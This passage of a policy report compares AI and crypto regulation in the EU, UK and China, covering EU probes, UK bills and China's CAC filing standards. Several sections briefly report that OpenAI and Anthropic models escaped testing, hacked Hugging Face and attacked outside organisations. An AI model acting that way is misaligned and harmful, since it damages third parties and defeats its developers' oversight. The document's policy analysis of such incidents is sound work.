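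The first case against a frontier developer may concern models that escaped from testing. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic later reported that Claude had attacked outside organisations during tests. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings, possibly not until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests.

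The Act may not cover these incidents, a doubt that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The sources in Bloomberg's report suggest instead that the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The official's reading makes the Commission's power depend on where the damage occurs, while the one in Bloomberg's report could cover a model that never leaves the laboratory. If either company contests a decision, the Court of Justice will have to choose between these readings.

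## The United Kingdom's choice between sector regulators and a single AI regulator

The European Commission alone supervises general-purpose models in the EU, but no British authority has that role. Computer Weekly counts at least 13 British regulators with responsibilities for AI, each working from its own statutes. None of them can block a model's release on the grounds that it is too dangerous, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The committee, made up of MPs and peers, wants a single AI regulator, but the government has kept the existing system.

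### One service under four regulators

The Conservative government chose this approach in a 2023 white paper, and Labour kept it. Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK* notes a shift in emphasis under Labour, from expecting regulators to use their enforcement powers on AI to encouraging them to promote innovation. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) applies its general rules on governance and managers' accountability to firms that use AI. The FCA's chief executive has said that it will concern itself only with "egregious failures that are not dealt with". The Competition and Markets Authority opened five merger investigations into AI partnerships and found in four that it lacked jurisdiction to go further. Amazon's investment in Anthropic, for instance, fell short of the thresholds for turnover and share of supply, so the authority did not assess the deal's effect on competition.

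Suppose a company launches a chatbot that examines photos of users' skin and tells them whether to see a doctor, and also runs a forum where users post their results. Four regulators would have an interest in these services.

| Regulator | Why the service falls under it | What it must ask |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) | The chatbot has a medical purpose | Does it meet the medical device rules? |
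| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | The company uses personal data | Is the use lawful, fair and no greater than necessary? |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) | The company provides a service to the public | Does the chatbot discriminate, for example by missing more cancers on dark skin? |
| Ofcom, the communications regulator | Users see each other's posts | Does the company deal with illegal posts and protect children from harmful ones? |

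The medical device rules are the only ones the chatbot must meet before it goes on sale. Manufacturers certify the lowest-risk devices themselves, and the MHRA is considering moving some AI software into a stricter class. The ICO and the EHRC confirmed to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February that they cannot refuse a new AI product in advance (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026). Companies must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of data, but it has no veto.

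The EHRC and the ICO could make conflicting demands of the company. To test whether the chatbot works equally well on all skin, the company needs photos from many people and probably a record of their ethnicity. The EHRC would want the company to have that evidence, but the ICO enforces a rule against collecting more personal data than necessary. William Malcolm, an executive director at the ICO, told the committee that collecting less data can sometimes make a system more biased. The ICO treats bias as a question of fairness under data protection law, so it can weigh both concerns itself. This makes a direct contradiction less likely than it appears from the two statutes.

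Without the forum, the chatbot might fall outside Ofcom's remit. The Online Safety Act covers services where users share content, search services and pornography sites. Andrew Breeze, a director at Ofcom, said that some chatbots and image generators are not clearly covered by the Act. Ofcom, like the European Commission, is investigating X over Grok, including whether the company took proper account of people's privacy, an issue that also falls within the ICO's remit.

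### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update Britain's 2018 rules for essential services and digital providers. It was not yet law in early December 2026, and its wording could still change. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, and the Lords were due to examine the Commons' changes on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

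The government added AI to the bill after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models escaped from testing. It tabled an amendment on October 19 to help it understand how such incidents happen and prevent more. Secondary legislation will set out the details after consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

Accounts of the clause differ in emphasis. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a power to gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that do not comply. Neither describes a power to approve a model before release.

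It is also unclear what would trigger the clause. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of an incident it would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller, whose company monitors its own AI agents, objects that a business cannot lose oversight it never had. A firm that had never supervised its agents could use the same argument to claim that the clause did not apply.

The rest of the bill extends the sector model. Ofcom would regulate data centres, and the ICO would regulate many IT service companies. Ofgem, the energy regulator, and a government department would share responsibility for large controllers of electricity demand. A cloud provider with its own data centres could face two sets of duties for the same operations. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* reports that Microsoft has asked for an exclusion to prevent this.

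Regulators could also designate a company as a "critical supplier". According to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School*, the test is whether disruption to its supplies would be likely to significantly affect the economy or the day-to-day functioning of society. Smith thinks this could cover an AI developer whose model an energy company or a data centre uses. Ofgem might then designate a developer that Ofcom had decided not to designate. Lord Birt proposed replacing the divided system with a single Office for Cyber Resilience, but the government opposed the idea, according to Mondaq.

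### The rejected shutdown power

In May, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, who now chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, proposed giving the Secretary of State the power to shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. Data centre operators would get as much notice as possible so that they could challenge the decision in the High Court, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Unlike the US bills on emergency orders, the test as reported has no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so the Secretary of State would have to decide what counted as catastrophic.

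The government did not endorse Sobel's amendment, and it rejected a similar "last resort" power that members of the House of Lords proposed later. The Cabinet Office said that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere, according to Mondaq (2026). This is a good argument about a model that runs on American servers, but it is weaker against the case for the amendment made by Andrea Miotti, head of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation. Miotti had in mind attackers who use data centres in Britain.

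### A ban, a licence or a coordinator

Sobel also introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by ControlAI, in September. The published text defines superintelligence as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it is able to overpower, evade or undermine the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly developed such a system could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

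The definition depends on what a system can do, so it applies even if no harm has happened, and it sets no minimum likelihood of harm. Intended benefits would not be a defence. But nobody would apply for permission under this bill. Prosecutors would have to prove the offence in court beyond reasonable doubt.

The draft makes recklessness easier to prove. If a developer's work materially improved certain abilities, such as hacking without human direction, the court would presume a substantial risk that the work could lead to superintelligence. Developers of ordinary frontier models could meet that condition, because new models often hack better than their predecessors. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer treated the risk in a way that a reasonable person with the same knowledge would not.

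The bill has no government backing. Its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, was scheduled for November 13. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described the bill as unlikely to get much further.

An earlier ControlAI paper, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, proposed a licensing system that would put the burden on developers instead. A developer would need a licence to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and would have to present detailed plans for reducing risk, including how to shut the system down. Large data centres would need a second type of licence. Companies that build applications on a licensed model would need a third, which they would receive automatically if they did not significantly increase the model's abilities. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI)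 would become the regulator. Some systems would be illegal, including any that surpassed human intelligence in general tasks.

Lord Holmes took a different approach in the House of Lords in 2023. The UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* would create an AI Authority to "ensure alignment of approach across relevant regulators" and look for gaps between their responsibilities. It contains no test for approving or refusing a model, and the Authority's listed functions do not include overruling a regulator. The ICO and Ofcom could therefore agree on an approach to chatbots and still reach different decisions, because their statutes would remain different.

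In November, a second parliamentary committee, covering business and science, called for a regulator that could delay or prohibit a model's deployment. It had heard that AI companies use different safety thresholds and judge their own compliance. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* explains that ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits. Every developer would then face the same threshold, if ministers defined it precisely.

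| Proposal | Test | Who decides | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown amendment | "Catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security | Secretary of State | Shutdown |
| Superintelligence bill | Ability to cause "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" | A criminal court | Prison or a fine |
| ControlAI's licensing proposal | Safety requirements above a computing threshold | AISI | Licence or refusal |
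| Lord Holmes's bill | None for individual models | Existing regulators | Whatever existing law allows |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | High risk of harm to human rights | A new AI body | Prior approval or refusal |
| Business committee | Limits that ministers set | A new regulator | Delay, prohibition or suspension |

### The case for a single regulator

The Joint Committee on Human Rights argues that British law applies to AI mainly when it is deployed, which leaves responsibility with the hospital or employer that uses a model and puts too little on the company that designed it. AISI tests frontier models, but only with the developers' consent. The committee's September report calls for a new AI bill that would ban some uses and require prior approval for others that pose a high risk to human rights. An independent body would set codes of practice, monitor harm and punish violations.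 Unless Parliament also took powers over AI away from the ICO, Ofcom and the other regulators, this body would be an additional authority for developers to satisfy rather than a single AI regulator.

Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, compared AI to medicines, which have their own regulator even though they also raise questions of privacy and human rights. Breeze replied that AI might be closer to electricity, a general-purpose technology that governments mostly regulate through its uses. Ofcom would want any coordinating body to delegate decisions within its expertise. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, wanted the government to fund existing regulators properly first. Her commission's budget stayed at £17.1 million from 2012, while Ofcom has about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. With such unequal resources, regulators may miss a discriminatory chatbot even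 where the law clearly covers it.

The ICO told the inquiry that the challenges AI poses to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. Regulators have an interest in keeping their powers, but Malcolm accepted that there were open questions about general-purpose models. Holmes, in *the urgent need for uk ai legislation now*, argues that several regulators without AI expertise amount to "no competent regulator at all". Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, worry instead that a central body could lack the specialist knowledge to judge AI in fields as different as healthcare and legal services.

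That worry applies mostly to products. Judging the skin chatbot takes medical expertise, but testing whether the underlying model can break into computer networks does not, and no sector regulator is responsible for that testing. Parliament could follow the EU by giving one authority power over general-purpose models and leaving most products to existing regulators.

### The government's case against a new law

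Ministers defend the sector model by arguing that regulators can tailor their rules to each use of AI. In August, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would consider compulsory testing before deployment if it became necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports*. The Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has since argued against a law on frontier models, saying that Britain could lose access to these models, most of which come from the United States and China, if it forced developers to accept independent tests. In Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, he says that having "no one to regulate" would be as bad as having no regulation.

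Evidence for this fear is limited. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Smith attributes the British delays to regulation. AI licensing cannot have caused them, because Britain has no AI statute, but other laws may have contributed. The higher EU figure fits Reynolds's argument better, but the EU also has different rules from Britain on data and online platforms.

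Both sides can cite what happened to AISI in September, when President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American laboratories had tested them. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that Britain then worked with the White House to keep its access. The episode supports the committees' complaint that voluntary testing is fragile. But if British law had required the tests, the companies would have had to choose between a legal duty in Britain and a request from their own president. They could have avoided that choice by not releasing the models in Britain.

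### Coordination between regulators

The ICO, the FCA, Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. Its plan for 2025–26 included studying how its members' rules apply to AI and resolving conflicts between them. In October 2025 it asked businesses about the difficulties they face in deploying AI agents. The FCA and the ICO are preparing a joint code of practice on AI. The EHRC and the MHRA are not members, though the EHRC took part in one of the forum's projects on fairness.

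An ICO audit of AI recruitment tools offers some evidence that a regulator can deal with problems that cross the boundaries between regulators. The audit found that some tools let recruiters filter candidates by protected characteristics, which raises discrimination issues as well as data protection ones. The companies accepted all of the ICO's recommendations, about 300 in total, but they had volunteered for the audit, and companies with more to hide could have declined to take part.

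The forum's own record provides less evidence of whether coordination works. Its joint research and guidance may prevent misunderstandings, but it cannot overrule members that reach opposite decisions on the same product. Malcolm also told the Joint Committee that companies sometimes criticise regulators' testing schemes, known as sandboxes, because they want answers from every relevant authority at once. The ICO supports joint sandboxes for this reason.

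### The Prime Minister's position in November 2026

On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told senior MPs that AI was approaching a "tipping point" and called for international safeguards. He wants humans to keep control of AI systems, developers to disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts to assess how companies manage those risks, and the public to benefit from AI. He hopes world leaders will agree to these principles in a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

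None of the four principles specifies when an authority should refuse a model. Two governments could insist on human control and still disagree about whether a particular model is controllable enough to release. AISI is expected to publish proposed international technical standards, which could narrow such disagreements if they include measurable thresholds. For now, Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered AISI's help in evaluating their models, so testing in Britain remains voluntary.

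## China's registration of generative AI services

China, unlike Britain, requires companies to let officials test many public chatbots and image generators before launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs the process and had accepted filings for 1,245 services by the end of October 2026. The legal test is nearly as open-ended as a national-interest test, but a national standard reduces much of it to numbers of test questions and pass rates.

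### A filing duty that works as a licence

The CAC and six other national agencies, including the ministries of public security and education, issued the governing rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in July 2023. AGORA provides the text in English. The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and universities that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there, so a developer can train a powerful model and use it internally without filing anything.

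Article 4 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services sets the substantive test. Services must uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and avoid prohibited content, such as material that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or spreads false information. Providers must also prevent discrimination, respect other people's rights and make their services more accurate. The article does not specify how serious or how likely a violation must be.

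Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". It does not mention approval. The filing procedure comes from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which let a company file up to ten working days after launch.

In practice, the CAC added a second, much stricter procedure for generative AI. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through both procedures. The lawyers, interviewed between April and June 2024, described the older algorithm filing as largely a formality but said the new procedure could involve several rounds of official testing and retraining. One said that "practice started first" and that formal law might follow later.

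Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who saw many companies merely register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. The lawyers' accounts fit Sheehan's description better. The filing is in effect a licence, because officials judge the product and can keep it offline.

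The CAC also punishes companies that skip the process. In April 2026 it made unfiled and unregistered services a priority of a national enforcement campaign. According to Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, the first stage dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products, although that figure includes other violations.

Later laws have added duties without replacing this procedure. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* describes a provision on AI in the Cybersecurity Law, as amended in October 2025, and rules on labelling AI-generated content that took effect in September 2025. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that separate measures on services that simulate human interaction came into force in July 2026, and that China's planning agency wants faster work on a general AI law.

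### From the provincial office to the central one

The Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes the filing process for a company that has trained its own chatbot and wants to offer it to the public. The company notifies the CAC's Guangdong provincial office and receives a filing form. It then does its own assessment of the chatbot and prepares a safety report, a user agreement, a privacy policy, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

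The company also provides two kinds of test account, one with its extra content filters on and one with them off. This lets officials see both how the model behaves by itself and what users would see.

The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the chatbot. If it is dissatisfied, it tells the company what to change, and the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model and applies again. Once satisfied, the office sends the application to the central CAC in Beijing, which reviews the documents again and does its own technical review. A company that passes receives a filing number to display on its product, while one that fails must repeat the filing process.

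Either office can therefore stop a launch, much as the regulator and the minister each can under Britain's Space Industry Act. The central office reviews everything a province approves, so it can correct a province that is too lenient, but it has less opportunity to correct one that is too strict. The guide describes no way for a company to appeal a provincial rejection to the central office, and the Interim Measures set no deadline for decisions and no procedure for challenging them.

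Some of the lawyers told Bit Wise that provincial offices ran their own tests, while others said the offices only forwarded documents. Practice may have differed between provinces or changed over time, and the Guangzhou guide settles the question only for Guangdong.

The CAC publishes successful filings but not refusals. One lawyer said that a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust its model and try again. But a company that runs out of money after several attempts has practically failed, and its case would not appear in any public record.

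### The lighter route for services built on filed models

A company that only calls another company's filed model, for instance to add a chatbot to a shopping app, can use a simpler procedure. It registers the app with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and does not need to submit a safety assessment report. The app must display the name and number of the model it uses, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

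The boundary between the two routes is uncertain. Writing better prompts or connecting a filed model to a company's documents would not normally require a full filing, according to Mondaq, but substantial retraining might. No published rule sets a threshold for retraining. Two provincial offices could therefore put the same retrained model on different routes, and only one would ask for a safety report.

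### How the standard turns a broad test into numbers

The standard GB/T 45654-2025 took effect in November 2025 and supports the CAC's work on filing and registration. It succeeded TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024. Government bodies and universities drafted the new standard together with companies that have to meet it, including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026).

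The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates socialist values, nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern harm to other people's rights. The last two, gross inaccuracy and unhelpful answers, matter mainly for sensitive uses such as medical advice. The company writes questions to bring out these risks, and a sample of the model's answers must reach a fixed score.

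| What the test measures | Size of the question bank | Questions sampled | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers avoid all 31 risks | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 for human checks and 1,000 for automated checks | At least 90% acceptable in each check |
| Whether the model refuses improper questions | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether the model answers legitimate questions | At least 500 | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

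The main text requires the 90% rate, while the refusal rates, bank sizes and sample sizes come from an appendix of reference methods. The third test stops a company from passing the second by making its model avoid politics altogether. Questions in the third test must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. With samples of 300, a model must refuse at least 285 of the improper questions and at most 15 of the legitimate ones.

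A company may not use a source of training data if more than 5% of the content sampled from it is illegal or "unhealthy". Under the reference method, people then check at least 4,000 items of each type of filtered data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

These numbers give every provincial office the same threshold, which the phrase "harming the nation's image" does not, but officials still have to judge the answers. If one reviewer finds 80 violations in 1,000 answers about Chinese history and society, the model scores 92% and passes. A reviewer with a stricter view of what harms the nation's image might find 120 in the same answers and fail the model at 88%. Each company also writes its own criteria for recognising the 31 risks, as the standard requires, so the criteria can differ between applications.

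Companies also have some freedom over the questions. The standard requires at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks concerning socialist values and discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums account for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, and a company could use the other 870 on subjects its model handles well. Officials can ask their own questions, but Bit Wise found no official information about what their tests contained.

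A model can also pass overall despite failing every question about one risk. If 50 of the 2,000 questions deal with that risk, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model that gives unacceptable answers to all 25 loses only 2.5 percentage points.

### What the test asks about dangerous capabilities

None of the 31 risks refers to weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of human control. Officials could count instructions for making a nerve agent as content that endangers national security or that other laws prohibit, but the standard does not require a company to test whether its model provides them. A 90% pass rate would also be a poor safeguard here, since an attacker may need only one correct answer.

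The tests examine a model's answers to questions, not what an AI agent could do with access to a computer network, which was the danger in the escapes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026. Under the standard, companies should also look for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and monitor for malicious inputs, but these checks mostly protect the service from attackers. Services for critical infrastructure or automatic control need protection appropriate to the level of risk, but the standard sets no numerical requirement for that protection.

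China's police have criticised the industry for a similar imbalance. In December 2026 the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau said that most operators still put their resources into reducing the number of wrong statements models produce, and lacked verifiable control over outputs and data (ITHome, *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况*, 2026). Companies have a reason to set these priorities, because the standard's clearest pass marks are for content.

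Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend evaluating dangerous capabilities before deployment, against preset thresholds, when the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. The CAC already has access to unfiltered models before their public launch, so China could do this without a new licensing procedure, but it would need suitable tests and people qualified to run them. The CAC may already run some such tests in private, but no published requirement specifies what level of capability would lead to a refusal.

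### Approvals, waiting times and differences between provinces

The number of approved services has grown quickly, and approvals through the lighter route have grown faster than those through the full one. The totals below come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* for 2024, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) for 2025, and Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and the Cyberspace Administration of China for 2026.

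| Date | Full filings | Lighter registrations |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 30, 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

These figures count services, and according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026), they do not equal the number of models or companies.

The average filing in Beijing took two months as of February 2026, after the city began giving applicants individual guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). A commercial guide from Tech Jacks Solutions estimates three to six months for a full filing and two to three for the lighter route. Some applications may take much longer. Apple completed the filing for its iPhone AI features on July 8, 2026, but the filing number reported in etnet's *蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號*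 (2026) contains the digits 20250616. If these digits are the application date, Apple waited more than a year. An average for completed filings would also leave out companies still revising their models.

Approvals are unevenly spread across the country. In January 2026, Beijing had more than 200 filed models, about 30% of the national total, and 147 registrations under the lighter route, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026). Guangdong, also a major technology centre, had only 47 registrations under that route in April, Yicai reported.

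Approval counts alone do not show whether Guangdong is stricter, because the provinces' application numbers are not public. An office that approves 47 of 50 applications, for example, is more lenient than one that approves 147 of 200. If one office were much stricter, companies could not easily avoid it. Shanghai's 2024 notice tells providers located in the city to apply to the city's own office, according to the summary in Mok (2024), *Announcement on Accepting the Record Filing of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. In the EU, by contrast, a provider that needs an outside conformity assessment can choose who carries it out.

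### Other agencies with other tests

Although seven agencies issued the Interim Measures, the CAC alone handles filings. The others keep their own powers, and the police used theirs in 2026 to inspect services that had already completed a filing or registration. More than 60% of the inspected companies had problems with how they obtained, labelled or used training data, and more than 200 services had not complied with the national cybersecurity grading system. The police bureau said that filing is an entry procedure and does not prove that a service is safe.

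The cybersecurity findings are consistent with the CAC's approvals, because the grading system is a separate legal duty. The findings on training data are harder to reconcile with the approvals. The standard requires companies to train and assess the people who label their data, yet inspectors found that one leading developer had left this entirely to a contractor and knew nothing about it. Either the filing review missed the problem or the problem arose afterwards. The inspectors' figures may overstate how common such problems are, if the police chose companies they already suspected.

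Exports are subject to a separate test. In October 2026 the ministries of commerce and science proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, according to UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*. A model with a CAC filing could still face restrictions on its transfer abroad. The commerce ministry would exempt companies that serve foreign users online without transferring the model itself, according to World Journal's *中國兩大AI模型完成登記 開放海外授權*. Since the Interim Measures protect only the public in mainland China, a developer that served only foreigners in this way would need neither a CAC filing nor an export licence.

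## Crypto-asset firms in the European Union

Crypto firms in the European Union can choose which national authority judges them, whereas China generally assigns a company to the office of the province where it is located. The Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) sets the same licensing conditions in every member state, and a licence from one authority is valid in all of them. The licensing rules have applied only since December 30, 2024, but the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national financial regulators, has already reviewed how one of those regulators applied the conditions to a particular firm.

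### One set of conditions and a choice of authority

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1114 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as MiCA, sets "uniform requirements" for businesses such as trading platforms and firms that hold customers' crypto-assets. MiCA's *Article 59*, as reproduced by micawtf, requires businesses to have a licence, which the law calls an authorisation, to provide these services in the Union. Banks, investment firms and some other financial companies need only notify their regulator.

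A crypto firm typically sets up one European base, gets a licence there and uses the licence's "passport" to serve customers in the other countries. Those countries' authorities do not examine the application again. Before deciding, the home authority has to consult another country's authority only if the applicant belongs to the same group as a bank, insurer or similar company licensed there. Under ESMA's *Article 64*, ESMA, the European Banking Authority or the authority of any country where the firm does business can later ask the home authority to check whether the firm still meets the conditions, but the home authority decides whether to withdraw the licence.

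Because of the passport, the most lenient authority determines whether a firm can operate across the EU. If 26 authorities would refuse an applicant and the 27th would license it, the firm can apply to the 27th and serve customers in all 27 countries.

### The grounds for refusal

ESMA's *Article 63* reproduces MiCA's main licensing test, which requires an authority to refuse a licence if it has "objective and demonstrable grounds" for any of four findings.

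| Ground for refusal | What the authority has to judge |
|---|---|
| The managers threaten the firm's sound management, its clients' interests or the integrity of the market, or expose it to a serious risk of money laundering | What counts as a threat, and when a risk is serious |
| The managers do not meet the suitability criteria | Whether each manager is fit for the role |
| Major shareholders do not have "sufficiently good repute" | Which past conduct disqualifies an owner |
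| The firm fails, or is "likely to fail", to meet any other licensing requirement | How likely a failure must be |

The applicant must supply evidence that it complies, and a common EU list specifies what the application must contain. But an authority needs demonstrable grounds to refuse, not just a general unease about the firm, and none of the four grounds includes a numerical threshold.

Suppose a firm holds crypto-assets for 20,000 customers and plans to have two million within a year. Its security systems work well now, but nobody has tested them with two million customers. Article 63 requires the authority to consider the "nature, scale and complexity" of the services the firm intends to provide. One authority might license the firm and check the systems as it grows. Another might refuse because it finds that the firm is likely to fail the security requirements within a year.

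The authority also has only 40 working days to decide after receiving a complete application. It can pause that period only once, for up to 20 working days, to request more information. If the firm needs six months to fix a problem, the authority has to either refuse the licence or grant it and trust the firm to finish the work afterwards.

Some of the authority's checks are optional, such as asking anti-money-laundering agencies whether they have investigated the applicant. Malta's financial regulator licensed the crypto exchange OKX in January 2025. In April, the country's anti-money-laundering agency fined OKX's Maltese company $1.2 million over violations dating back to 2023, according to Cointelegraph's *Malta's MiCA licensing comes under scrutiny from EU regulator* (2025). The two decisions are compatible, since a firm can be fined for past violations and still qualify for a licence,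 but another authority might have waited for the result of the investigation.

ESMA has tried to narrow such differences with guidance on licensing, including on how much executives should know about crypto technology. It expects national authorities to follow the guidance, but they still make the licensing decisions.

### The review of Malta

The Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA) was among the first to issue licences under MiCA. CoinGeek's *EU regulatory review criticizes Malta MiCA licensing process* reports that in June 2025 Reuters quoted a senior regulatory official who doubted that one of the EU's smallest countries could approve so many firms so quickly and still check them properly. ESMA's board had opened a fast-track peer review in April of how the MFSA had licensed and supervised one firm, which ESMA did not name. Hogan Lovells' *MICA CASP authorisations* describes the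 review as meant to bring national practices closer together and prevent firms from exploiting differences between countries. Most national authorities were still processing applications at the time, so they could apply the review's lessons.

The reviewers came from ESMA, the European Banking Authority and national regulators. They rated the MFSA on three subjects, which PwC's *Malta sets the standard* (2025) describes.

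| What the reviewers examined | Rating |
|---|---|
| Whether the MFSA had checked thoroughly that the firm met the licensing conditions | Partially meets expectations |
| Whether it had used its powers well in response to events after licensing | Largely meets expectations |
| Whether it had enough staff and a suitable organisation | Fully meets expectations |

*ESMA Peer Review Finds Malta's MFSA Rushed Crypto Firm Authorisation Under MiCA* (Low, 2025) quotes the review's main finding that "several material issues remained unresolved at the time of the authorisation". The MFSA had not adequately assessed the firm's growth plans, conflicts of interest, governance, computer systems or arrangements for holding customers' assets. The firm had not finished correcting the faults behind earlier enforcement cases, and other cases were still open. The reviewers asked why the MFSA had not made the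 firm fix the main problems before the licence took effect. They concluded that the whole process should have been more thorough and taken longer.

According to Mamo TCV's *ESMA supports MFSA's MiCA approach*, the reviewers also acknowledged that crypto business models are new and that the MFSA already knew the firm well from Malta's earlier national licensing system. That familiarity may explain why the MFSA moved quickly, but it is a weaker excuse for passing over the unresolved enforcement cases, which an authority that knew the firm well should have considered.

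Malta accepted the recommendations but interpreted the results favourably. The MFSA (2025) said the review confirmed that it was "largely meeting expectations" overall. This is a fair average of the three ratings, but the lowest was for licensing, the step every other country relies on. Christopher Buttigieg, the MFSA's head of supervision, told BusinessNow.mt that the authority would carry out all the recommendations by the end of September 2025 and have its internal auditors confirm this. He also defended its record. When Malta introduced its own crypto licences, more than 180 companies had registered, but only 13 obtained one.

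ESMA also recommended that the other national authorities examine whether a firm's controls can keep up with its expected growth, check that it can block malicious transactions, and share what they know about significant firms. The reviewers looked at only one file in one country, so their findings cannot show whether Malta was more lenient than other EU countries.

### The French warning and the call for central supervision

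In September 2025 the French, Austrian and Italian market regulators (the AMF, FMA and Consob) called for ESMA to license, supervise and penalise the most significant crypto firms itself. Their paper, *European crypto-asset markets' framework*, argues that MiCA's first months revealed significant differences between countries, and that guidance and cooperation quickly reach their limits. The ten largest platforms handle 90% of crypto trading, and each can serve the whole Union from one country. The three regulators wanted to follow the model used in banking, where the European Central Bank directly supervises the largest banks. Under their proposal, ESMA could also take over the supervision of smaller firms case by case if they posed particular risks.

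The AMF's president, Marie-Anne Barbat-Layani, said that France might refuse to recognise another country's licence. She compared this to an "atomic weapon" and said it would be legally very complex and a bad signal for the single market, but was still an option (The Express Tribune, 2025). She accused platforms of "regulatory shopping" for "a weak link" that would license them on easier terms, but gave no specific examples. If France did refuse, a firm could operate lawfully in Malta but be barred from France under the same licensing conditions.

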